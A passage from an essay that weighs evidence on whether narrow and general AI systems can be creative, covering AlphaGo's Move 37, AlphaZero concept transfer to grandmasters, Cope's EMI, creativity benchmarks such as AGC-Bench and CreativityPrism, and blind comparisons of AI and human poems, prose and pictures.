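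Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The match report in the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* calls the move the apparent turning point of the game. Lee, quoted on Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, said afterwards that he had thought of the program as merely a machine calculating probabilities until he saw this move, and that the move was surely creative. It was probably not a lucky error. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a later Go program, would also have played it after one preliminary exchange.

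Move 37 therefore meets Boden's three conditions. Nobody expected it, it was new to the professionals who watched, and it helped win the game. The system that played it could do nothing but play Go. Lee's move 78, which won him the fourth game, had the same 1 in 10,000 probability, so the best human player could find moves just as unlikely. But one famous move is weak evidence of creative ability, because people picked it out of a five-game match afterwards. A later experiment looked for new ideas more systematically.

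### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations. In Boden's terms, these rediscoveries were at most psychologically creative, since people already knew those concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people did not already have.

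The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a second list of numbers, a vector, that picks out some pattern in the activations. To find one, they took a position and compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that its search had considered. They then solved

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

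Here $v$ is the concept vector, and $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred and the worse continuation, up to a depth of $T$ moves. The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred continuation as in the worse one at every step. Minimising $\lVert v \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $v$, pushes most entries to zero, which removes irrelevant information. Schut and colleagues used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed, to find concepts it had learned late in training.

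This produced many vectors, most of them useless. Schut and colleagues first kept only the concepts that could be taught to another program. For each one, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating that concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only the vectors that could be rebuilt better from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of those left.

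Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each got three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, but was not told what the concepts were. They first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
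| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the black king's defences. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, normally valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, normally valued at six together, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

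The experiment was small and had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved partly because the examples prompted them to look for strange moves. It also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The claim that the ideas were new rests on a comparison with a sample of human games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the individual elements were often already known, but AlphaZero combined them in a new way in these positions. Human creativity often consists of new combinations too, and grandmasters described the ideas as clever, "something new" and "not natural". This is reasonable evidence that a narrow system produced ideas that some of the world's best players had missed and could learn from.

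### Cope's music program

A defender of premise 2 might say that games are a special case because their rules determine who wins, regardless of anyone's opinion. Music has no such objective test. Hofstadter also made a forecast about music in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he considered the suggestion that a cheap, mass-produced music box might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written, and called it a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit".

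David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work in 1981 on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI). He had been unable to compose for months and turned to a computer in desperation. In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter summarises the program's method as "chop up" and "reassemble". Given a set of pieces by one composer, EMI finds recurring structures, cuts the music into fragments, and joins the fragments in a new order.

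Two constraints keep the result coherent. First, each voice must move from note to note much as it does in the originals, so one fragment can follow another only if they join smoothly. Second, a fragment must go in a place similar to the one it had in the original, so a phrase that closed a section in Chopin should close a section in the new piece. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a piece has to fit its neighbours and belong in that part of the picture.

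In 1995, Hofstadter found an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin in one of Cope's books and played it on his piano. He noticed a few small flaws, but the piece seemed new, expressive and unmistakably like Chopin, and he was "truly shaken". He had not found the program's basic principles especially promising, and he says he would have paid little attention to it if he had only read about them.

He then began testing audiences at his lectures by playing short two-voice pieces, at least one by Bach and at least one by EMI, and asking people to vote on which was which. About two thirds usually identified the genuine Bach, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. When he played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI at the Eastman School of Music, an American conservatory, almost all the composition and theory teachers got them the wrong way round. The Computer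 History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* describes another test Hofstadter organised, in which the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in Bach's style, one by Bach, one by EMI and one by the music theorist Steve Larson. The audience chose EMI's as the real Bach.

These were informal votes on a few short pieces, and somebody had chosen which of EMI's pieces to play. The human pianist may also have helped EMI in the concert hall. Cope had released an album of EMI's work played on a Disklavier, a piano that plays itself, and complained that the first three reviews were negative because it sounded stiff. Even so, if experts at a leading conservatory confuse a program's mazurka with one of Chopin's, a narrow system can probably write music at a professional level.

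It is harder to say whether EMI matched Chopin. Listeners might be responding to superficial trademarks of his style and missing something deeper, although Hofstadter was unsure that the two could be separated. He worried that Chopin, music, or the human mind might be shallower than he had thought. But EMI's mazurka may have moved him because the program built it from fragments of Chopin's music, so some of the feeling in it was probably Chopin's. A program that rearranges a composer's phrases can write another piece in his style, but the composer has to invent the style first.

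### A poetry generator without a judge

Early poetry programs were narrow systems with rules for producing work but no way of telling good work from bad. In 1959, Theo Lutz programmed a Zuse Z22 computer in Stuttgart to write what he called stochastic texts. He stored sixteen nouns and sixteen adjectives or similar words from Franz Kafka's novel *The Castle*. The program used random numbers to pick a quantifier ("a", "every", "no" or "not every"), a noun and a descriptive word, and put "is" between the last two. It then joined two such sentences with a word like "and", or left them separate. One result, in translation, reads "Not every look is near. No village is late."

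There are 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 possible sentences of this kind, and about four million ways of pairing them. Most of the pairs had never been written before, and some are haunting. But the program was as likely to print a dull pair as a haunting one, so readers had to find the good lines themselves. As with the machine that writes 10,000 sonnets, much of the creative work was in the selection.

Lutz could not have fixed this by adding AlphaGo's kind of search, because he had no reliable test of whether a sentence about a village was any good. Resemblance to Kafka would have been only a rough substitute. A Go program, by contrast, can play a position to the end to determine the winner, and EMI could at least check a new piece against the patterns in Chopin's. LLMs approach verse differently, by learning from a vast range of writing.

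### What the successful systems had in common

AlphaGo, AlphaZero and EMI each had a fixed space of possibilities and a usable measure of success. In Go and chess, the rules define the space and the result of the game is the measure. For EMI, the space was the set of ways to rearrange a composer's fragments, and the measure was resemblance to the originals. Resemblance is a much weaker guide to quality because it can be used to reject clumsy joins but not to identify a piece better than anything Chopin wrote.

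In every case, people supplied both the material or rules and the test of success. They invented Go and chess, Chopin wrote the mazurkas, and Cope decided which features of a style his program should preserve. AlphaZero needed no human games, but it did need the rules and a definition of winning. This explains why narrow systems did so well in games but were much less impressive in verse, where nobody had written down a good test of success.

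One objection is that these systems search rather than create. On this view, Move 37 was already among the legal moves, and AlphaGo found it by trying many possibilities and keeping the one that scored best, so the real creativity belonged to whoever invented the game or to the programmers who worked out how to search it.

But much human creativity is also search. Boden's exploratory creativity is the search of an existing space, and she estimates that it accounts for nearly all of people's creative work. Lee did not invent Go either, but nobody concludes that his move 78 was uncreative. *David Cope and Emily* (2010), a reposted newspaper profile, reports that Cope believed all music was essentially "inspired plagiarism", in which composers recombine what they have heard. That is an exaggeration if it means that nobody ever invents a style, but it fairly describes much music.

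A grandmaster considers far fewer positions than a chess program and relies on principles such as keeping the king safe. Schut and colleagues suggest that these principles bias people towards certain ideas, while AlphaZero is not bound by them. People therefore search more efficiently but may also miss some good moves. These differences don't make only the human or only the program creative, at least if creativity is judged by the product.

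The objection is stronger when applied to transformational creativity. Hassabis calls Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential but says that true invention would mean creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. None of the systems in this section could have done that. AlphaGo could not change the rules of Go or evaluate whether a different game would be more interesting.

Premise 2 is therefore false as a general claim. Narrow systems have produced original work at the level of the best living players in Go and chess, and short pieces in established musical styles that experts mistook for genuine examples. A more limited claim still holds: a narrow system depends on people to define the space it works in and to supply a test of success. That excludes arts such as poetry, where good tests are hard to write down, and the founding of new arts and sciences, where the space does not exist yet. Hassabis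 similarly argues that DeepMind's specialised models are impressive, but that fundamental breakthroughs in science will need general systems that can connect different subjects.

Even this limited claim does not show that one general system must do all the work. A person can define the problem and a narrow system can solve it, as happened with Go. If defining problems and judging results turn out to be separate skills, machines might acquire them one at a time.

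## Is creativity one ability or many?

Machines can acquire creative skills one at a time only if those skills are separable. According to Premise 1, the best human creativity rests on a general ability, which suggests that the skills are not separable in people. If creativity is general, someone who writes original poems should also tend to be inventive in engineering or mathematics, and practice in one field should help in the others. If it is specific to each field, a person's poems should be a poor guide to how good their inventions would be.

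### The debate about people

The psychologist John Baer argues that creativity is specific to each field. Loughran and O'Neill, in *Is Computational Creativity Domain General?*, describe his practical case for assuming this even without proof. Teachers who train students in their own field lose nothing if creativity turns out to be general, while those who rely on general creative-thinking exercises could waste much of their effort if it turns out to be specific. This may be a good reason for schools to teach creativity within each field, but it is not evidence that creativity is in fact specific.

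Jonathan Plucker and Ronald Beghetto conclude that creativity is probably general but can look specific. One possible reason is that people have time to master only a few fields, so even a very general talent would show in only a few. Loughran and O'Neill thought researchers were leaning towards Baer's side.

Large surveys of people's creative activities and achievements support the view that creativity is partly one ability and partly many. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports that these surveys find moderate correlations between fields such as visual art, writing, humour and science, along with a lot of variation specific to each field.

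The surveys could underestimate or overestimate how general creative ability is. A gifted poet who never studied engineering will report no inventions, even if she could have become an inventor. But free time, money and education help people achieve things in several fields, which would produce correlations even if those fields drew on no common creative ability.

### Divergent thinking and word association

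Short tests partly avoid these problems because nobody needs years of training to take them. Most measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas in response to an open question. In the Alternative Uses Task, people list uses for a familiar object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick, where building a house is a typical answer and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. People usually have to rate the answers, so the scores depend on the raters' opinions.

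The Divergent Association Task is quicker to score. People list ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible, and a computer scores the first seven valid ones. It uses an embedding for each word, which is a list of numbers that a language model has learned from the contexts in which the word appears. The score is

$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{21} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\big)$$

Here $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the embeddings of two of the words, and $\cos$ is their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for words used in similar ways. Seven words make 21 pairs, so the score is 100 times the average distance between the words in a pair. For example, an average similarity of 0.2 gives a score of 80. Scores typically fall between 50 and 100.

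*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs dating from January 2023 to June 2025 with 100,000 people on this task. Half the people were women, five age groups were equally represented, and about 80% lived in the United States, with the rest in four other English-speaking countries. Each model produced 500 lists. Several models beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people, and the gap was wider for the top tenth.

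Earlier studies were more favourable to the models. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people on the same task when it always chose the most likely next word. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues got their best GPT-4 results, an average higher than 72% of human scores, by making its word choices more random. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) found that GPT-4 outscored 151 people on this task, the Alternative Uses Task, and a task about the consequences of unlikely events.

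*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such contradictions mainly to differences in method. The models' training data may also have included the classic tests, so *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* recommends treating GPT-4's lead over the 151 people as an upper bound.

The comparison with the top half of people is slightly unfair to the models. The researchers selected those people by their scores on this same task, so some of them may have been lucky, whereas each model's score is an average over 500 attempts. On the other hand, the scoring ignores repetition between lists, which makes the models seem less creative. GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90% of its lists and GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70%, while the most common human choice, "car", appeared in 1.4%.

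It is also unclear how much creativity the task measures. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) points out that in people it mainly captures novelty, which is only half of the standard definition, and compares LLMs with two programs that are not creative, one that picks words at random and one built to exploit the scoring method. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues did show that models were following the instructions, since every model scored lower when told only to list ten words. But one short task cannot show whether creativity is general. To find out, researchers need scores from the same models on many kinds of creative work.

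### What AGC-Bench measures

Beaty and colleagues assembled such a collection by screening 3,101 papers on AI creativity, in which they found 497 different benchmarks. The first release, from July 2026, contains 78 datasets. The analysis excludes the 11 that involve images and uses the other 67, which the researchers class as text-only. They tested 83 models released between 2024 and 2026 on up to 50 items from each dataset, and grouped the datasets into six domains.

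| Domain | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | List ten words that are as different from each other as possible |
| Problem solving | Open a jammed desk drawer with items such as a keyring, a coaster and an ice cube tray |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | Suggest future research after reading parts of a scientific paper |
| Story and narrative | Write a first-person story about an art student in a darkroom |
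| Figurative language | Find a metaphor for having wrestled with a decision for years |
| Humour | Write a funny observation about everyday life |

Formulas score most of the datasets, for example by comparing an answer with a reference answer. LLM judges score about two dozen. Three LLMs served as judges, and two of them rated each answer. Some judges are more generous than others, so a model could gain an advantage just from being assigned lenient ones. Beaty and colleagues corrected for this with a statistical model of how judges give marks:

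$$P(\text{rating} \ge k+1) = \sigma\big(\alpha_r(\theta_p - \beta_{r,k})\big)$$

The left side is the probability that judge $r$ gives answer $p$ a mark above $k$. The quality of the answer is $\theta_p$, with 0 as the average. The threshold $\beta_{r,k}$ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving a mark above $k$, so lenient judges have low thresholds. $\alpha_r$ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with $\sigma(0) = 0.5$.

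The typical threshold was about 0 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and about −0.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. If $\alpha_r$ is 1 for both, an average answer has a 50% chance of getting the higher mark from Gemini and a 71% chance from GPT-4.1 mini. Once the thresholds are known, a high mark from GPT-4.1 mini, the more lenient judge, counts for less. Correcting for leniency made little difference to the ranking of models, and the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a correlation of 0.95.

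### One factor among 83 models

Factor analysis is a way to test whether a few underlying quantities could account for the correlations among many scores. If pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and physics, one factor might account for all three results. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, known as *g*, on this kind of evidence. The calculation shows how strong a factor is, but researchers have to work out what it represents.

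Beaty and colleagues gave each model an average score in each domain, which produced a table with 83 rows and six columns. Suppose each column is rescaled to have a variance of 1, so that the total variance is 6. The next step is to find the weighted combination of the six columns that accounts for as much of this total as possible. The amount it accounts for is the first eigenvalue. If the domains were completely unrelated, it would be 1, and if they were perfectly correlated, it would be 6. The result was 4.89, so the share of the variance that this one factor explains is

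$$\frac{4.89}{6} = 0.815 = 81.5\%$$

The first eigenvalue is 4.89, while the other five add up to 1.11 and none is above 0.47. Chance is a very unlikely explanation, because when Beaty and colleagues analysed 1,000 tables of random numbers, 95% of the first eigenvalues were below about 1.53. If every pair of domains were equally correlated, an eigenvalue of 4.89 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.78, so a model that does well at metaphors probably also does well at problem solving. The researchers call this shared factor *C*. It hardly changed when they left out the story domain or analysed random subsets of 60 models.

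The 81.5% is a share of the differences between these models' average scores, not a share of creativity. A model can still be much stronger in some domains than in others. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came first in problem solving but was not among the top five in any other domain. Google's Gemma 4 31B was ninth overall but made the top five in three domains.

### Reasoning, knowledge and instructions to be creative

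*C* might just be general intelligence, so Beaty and colleagues compared the benchmark's overall creativity scores with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge. They used letter puzzles to measure fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In an easy example, *abc* becomes *abd*, so *ijk* should become *ijl*. The actual puzzles use shuffled alphabets, so a model has to work out the rule instead of remembering similar examples. Creativity scores had a correlation of 0.55 with scores on the letter puzzles and 0.62 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

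These correlations are substantial but well short of 1. *C* still explained 76.8% of the variance after the researchers removed the part of each domain score that the letter puzzles could predict. But *C* had a correlation of 0.77 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. *C* is therefore closer to general capability than the letter puzzles alone suggest, and controlling only for the puzzles was a fairly weak check.

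Beaty and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling 18 models either to "be creative" or to "be effective" on five tasks. In a separate test, they switched reasoning on or off in ten models. Changing the instructions had an effect size of 1.40, while changing the reasoning setting had an effect size of only 0.34. The effect size is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements.

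This is good evidence that the five tasks measure something besides reasoning. It is weaker evidence about *C*, because the five tasks are separate from the 67 datasets and have their own scoring, which rewards novelty and diversity. Telling a model to be creative steers it towards both. The two experiments also used different sets of models.

### People and models on the same five tasks

The five tasks allow a direct comparison with people: alternative uses, scientific ideas, design problems, metaphor completion and short stories. After excluding invalid responses, Beaty and colleagues had results from 201 people and 80 models. They measured consistency across tasks with Cronbach's alpha, which is close to 1 when those who score highly on one task also score highly on the others. Alpha was 0.64 for models and 0.42 for people, so creativity was more general in the models.

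The low figure for people is consistent with the moderate correlations in surveys. Together they support a weak version of premise 1, in which a general ability contributes to creative work but does not determine it. But short tasks cannot show what the best poets and mathematicians rely on. The higher figure for models does not support premise 1, because developers train each LLM on text from almost every field, whereas a poet and a physicist spend years learning different things.

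The top person scored 0.65 standard deviations and the top model, Kimi K2, scored 0.53. That lead is small, and one person's result is weak evidence about human creativity in general. The examples also suggest that the scores are a rough guide to quality, since many readers would prefer the model's ideas. When asked for uses for a brick, the top person's ideas included a paperweight, a door stop and a visual aid for a class on updating your devices. Kimi K2 suggested a pretend phone for people on a digital detox and a gavel for silencing Zoom meetings.

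### CreativityPrism and the case for several abilities

An earlier study, *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), found less evidence of a general ability in models. It tested 17 models on eight tasks in three domains: divergent thinking, creative writing, and logical reasoning (mathematics and coding). It used 17 measures of quality, novelty and diversity. The correlation between pairs of measures averaged 0.49 within the same domain and 0.34 across different domains, so doing well in one domain was only a modest sign of doing well in another.

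Measures of novelty agreed least. A measure of surprise in short stories had a correlation of −0.25 with a measure of unusual technique in computer programs. This is partly because the programming measure counts techniques that human solutions do not use, so nonsensical code would get a perfect score. But Hou and colleagues think the more basic reason is that novelty depends on what a work is compared with. One measure might compare a model's answer with published text, another with known solutions and another with common associations. There is no reason to expect a model to be equally unusual in all three respects.

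The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Hou and colleagues correlated individual measures, whereas Beaty and colleagues correlated averages over many datasets. Averaging cancels out the peculiarities of individual tests and leaves what they have in common. The domain averages that Hou and colleagues published correlate with one another at 0.62 to 0.68 across the 17 models. These correlations correspond to a single factor that explains about 77% of the variance, close to the 81.5% in AGC-Bench.

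An alpha of 0.64 on five tasks implies an average correlation between tasks of about 0.26, far below the 0.78 for AGC-Bench's domain averages. Creativity in models therefore looks like one ability when researchers average over many tests, but like several when they compare individual tests. Because scores on one task only weakly predict scores on another, someone who wants to know whether a model can write a good detective story should test it on detective stories.

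### What the common factor might be

One explanation for *C* is that some models are better trained than others. A company with more computing power, better data and more staff can improve its model's jokes, stories and scientific ideas at once. Among the 42 models whose size is public, bigger ones tended to be more creative, with a correlation of 0.69. Many of the formulas in AGC-Bench also reward matching a reference answer, which any competent model should be good at, creative or not.

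Hou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest models led smaller ones by 0.24 in logical reasoning and 0.18 in creative writing but only 0.07 in divergent thinking. Hou and colleagues suggest that companies train their models to reason and write but put no special effort into divergent thinking. If so, the pattern of scores partly reflects what companies chose to work on.

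Shared biases among the AI judges could also produce a common factor. If all three judges give higher scores to the same polished style, a model that writes in that style will score well on stories, metaphors and jokes. The correction for leniency would not remove this bias because it only adjusts for differences between judges. AI judges seem to share some biases. In a collection of 718 short stories, human raters scored people's stories and GPT-4's almost equally, at 2.93 and 2.94 out of 5. A GPT-based judge scored GPT-4's stories 0.83 points higher than people's, and AGC-Judge, which Beaty and colleagues trained on the corrected ratings, scored them 0.51 points higher.

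But shared tastes cannot be the whole explanation, because a single factor still accounted for 73.6% of the variance on datasets scored only by formulas, compared with 85.5% on those scored by AI judges. The judges may have strengthened the factor, but the two groups of datasets also differ in other ways.

The ranking also depends heavily on how researchers define and measure creativity. For the 80 models tested on both AGC-Bench and the five tasks, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.56. Ministral 8B, a small model from the French company Mistral, rose from 69th to 3rd. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. If both sets of tests measured one creative ability well, such large changes should be rare.

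Neither study tests transformational creativity, in which someone changes the rules of a field. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which would be hard to fill using tasks with instructions and a scoring method. A model could score highest in all six domains without being able to invent a new kind of music or mathematics.

### A shared factor is not a missing ingredient

*C* may not be the single thing that machines lack according to premise 4, because a strong common factor can appear even when no common ingredient exists. Suppose that humour depends on one kind of training data, metaphor on another and scientific ideas on feedback from scientists. If the richest developers supplied all three and the poorest supplied none, scores in the three domains would rise and fall together. Factor analysis would then find one strong factor, although improving any one ingredient would help in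 only one domain.

Factor analysis also cannot detect an ability that every model completely lacks, because it uses only differences between models. If all 83 models were as unable as GPT-5 to store new memories, for example, that weakness could limit them all equally without affecting the 81.5% figure. The result therefore cannot show whether all the models are missing some ability.

Current models already have *C* in different amounts. If *C* reflects a real shared ability, this variation fits gradual improvement better than a sudden breakthrough. The best human work may also require something that none of the 83 models has and none of the 67 datasets measures.

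## General-purpose models compared with writers and artists

Premise 3 is that today's general-purpose systems lack the ability behind the best human creativity, and that scaling will not supply it. Finished poems, stories, songs and pictures test this more directly than the short tasks in AGC-Bench. Most of the evidence comes from blind comparisons, in which people judge works without knowing who or what made them.

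### Poems that lay readers preferred

The best-known comparison comes from Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*. They collected five poems by each of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, and asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in each poet's style. They used the first five it produced instead of picking the best. Each of 1,634 participants read one poet's poems mixed with the imitations and guessed which were which. Participants were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

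In a second experiment, 696 other people rated ten of the poems on a seven-point scale. They rated the AI poems about one point higher than the human poems for overall quality. The AI poems also scored higher on every other quality except originality, where the difference was not significant. This was despite a prejudice against AI, as labelling a poem as AI-written lowered its ratings by about 0.8 points compared with labelling it as a human poet's. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), which reanalyses the ratings of the 230 people who saw no label, concludes that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it.

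About 90% of the participants in the guessing experiment read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that such readers preferred the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. Ernest Davis accepts this explanation but rejects the word "indistinguishable". In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), he found that nearly all the AI poems had a regular metre and a simple rhyme scheme, and that one was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*.

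Davis proposed classifying a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule gets about 88% of the poems right. He devised it after seeing them, but it also correctly classifies 85% of the 702 poems in a printed anthology as human. The participants seem to have taken rhyme as a sign of a human author, but 89% of the AI poems rhymed throughout, compared with only 40% of the human ones.

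Readers who know more about poetry have not done much better with newer AI poems. In *Creating a digital poet* (February 2026), 50 humanities students and graduates judged poems by established poets and by Naomi Efron, a digital poet the researchers developed in a workshop. They attributed 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to people. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry* (July 2026), 16 readers with knowledge of English poetry correctly identified 45% of the AI poems and 42.5% of the human ones. Both panels were small, and neither was made up of poetry editors. Failing to tell whether a person or an AI wrote a poem also doesn't mean a reader thinks the poem is good.

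### Fine-tuning on a single author

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. These writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. All worked from the same instructions, which contained 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The 28 writers, serving as expert readers, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the quality of passages in pairs, one human and one AI. The writers never judged their own passages.

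The researchers repeated the comparison after fine-tuning GPT-4o, which means training it further on a specialised set of examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors on the list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage. For each author, the researchers then trained a separate copy of the model to produce the author's passages from these descriptions. The training data did not include the original passages that the human writers' assignments were based on.

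| Readers | Question | Odds ratio, prompting only | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | Chance of choosing the fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| MFA-trained | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI. The ratio divides the odds that readers choose the AI passage by the odds that they choose the human one, so it can make a lead look larger than it is. If the AI wins 74% of comparisons, its odds are 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, and the human's are 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35, which gives an odds ratio of about 8.

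With prompting alone, the MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while general readers already thought the AI passages were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper with 131 lay judges, reports that experts chose the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62% after it. In interviews afterwards, the expert writers described losing confidence in their own taste.

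Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing common faults in the models' writing, especially clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

This result counts against premise 3, because fine-tuning is an established technique and the researchers needed no new general method. The median cost of training a model and generating 100,000 words with it was $81 per author, and the models for authors with more training text were not noticeably better. GPT-4o could apparently write much better than it normally did, and some specialised training was enough to bring this out. The experiment also complicates the contrast between narrow and general systems, since the best prose came from making a general model more specialised.

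A defender of premise 3 could reply that the task favored the models. Each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers' instructions included only 20 excerpts. The task also specified what would happen in each passage and whose style to imitate. Han Kang did not compete, so the study cannot show whether a model writes as well as she does. The experts' preference for the AI's writing quality was also modest (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio: 1.16 to 3.02) and was based on only one passage from each of the 30 models. Still, several of the human writers have since won major fellowships or book contracts, and the writers had as much time as they wanted. It is fair to conclude that a fine-tuned model from 2024 could match emerging professionals at short passages in an established style.

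### Longer fiction

*The AI Fiction Paradox*, an essay from March 2026, argues that full-length fiction remains difficult for models despite their results with poetry. Early findings from its authors' study of complete AI-generated novels suggest that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organise the work, so one bad novel is weak evidence of what a model can do.

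Writers have fairly consistent complaints about stories that models write without help. *Fabula* (2026), a June paper about a writing assistant, lists repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and moralistic, predictable endings, but adds that newer models are improving. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which professional writers applied a set of creativity tests to short stories. The models' stories passed between a tenth and a third as many tests as stories by successful authors. Those models are now old, so the gap may have changed.

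Developers can change some of these habits more easily than others. *StoryScope* (April 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than earlier models. But AI fiction was still distinguishable by its narrative choices after the researchers removed the surface style. This suggests that fixing the sentences leaves the plotting mostly unchanged, and a novel depends on plotting far more than a 450-word passage does. It doesn't prove that the stories are worse, since a distinctive novelist also makes recognisable choices.

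### Pictures, songs and jokes

In a 2024 study of images, *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, viewers could not reliably tell AI pictures from human ones and liked the AI pictures more. Human work came out ahead in a harder test. For *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity* (November 2025), Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues asked 27 visual artists and 26 other people to imagine pictures based on abstract shapes. Participants had 45 seconds to think about each shape, then listed their ideas and had up to two minutes to draw one.

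The researchers fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on the participants' drawings and gave it the same shapes to work from. In the "self-guided" condition, they prompted it only for a monochrome children's drawing. In the "human-inspired" condition, they added to the prompt an idea from one of the participants, such as a whale or a camping tent. Then 255 people who did not know where the pictures came from rated 1,000 of them for qualities such as originality and vividness, and the researchers combined these ratings into a creativity score.

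The artists scored highest. The non-artists scored 0.42 points lower, the model's human-inspired pictures 0.51 points lower, and its self-guided pictures 0.97 points lower. Adding a person's idea to the prompt therefore closed almost half the gap between the model and the artists, and the model's overall score was then not significantly different from the non-artists' score.

Rondini and colleagues conclude that image models are not yet autonomous creative agents. That seems right for the model they tested, Stable Diffusion XL, but it dates from 2023, and asking it for a children's drawing was an odd way to compare it with trained artists. It also makes only pictures, so its failure is weak evidence about general-purpose systems. It lacked an idea of what to draw, and a language model connected to an image generator could suggest one, such as a whale, without human help. The experiment did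 not test whether such suggestions would be as good as people's.

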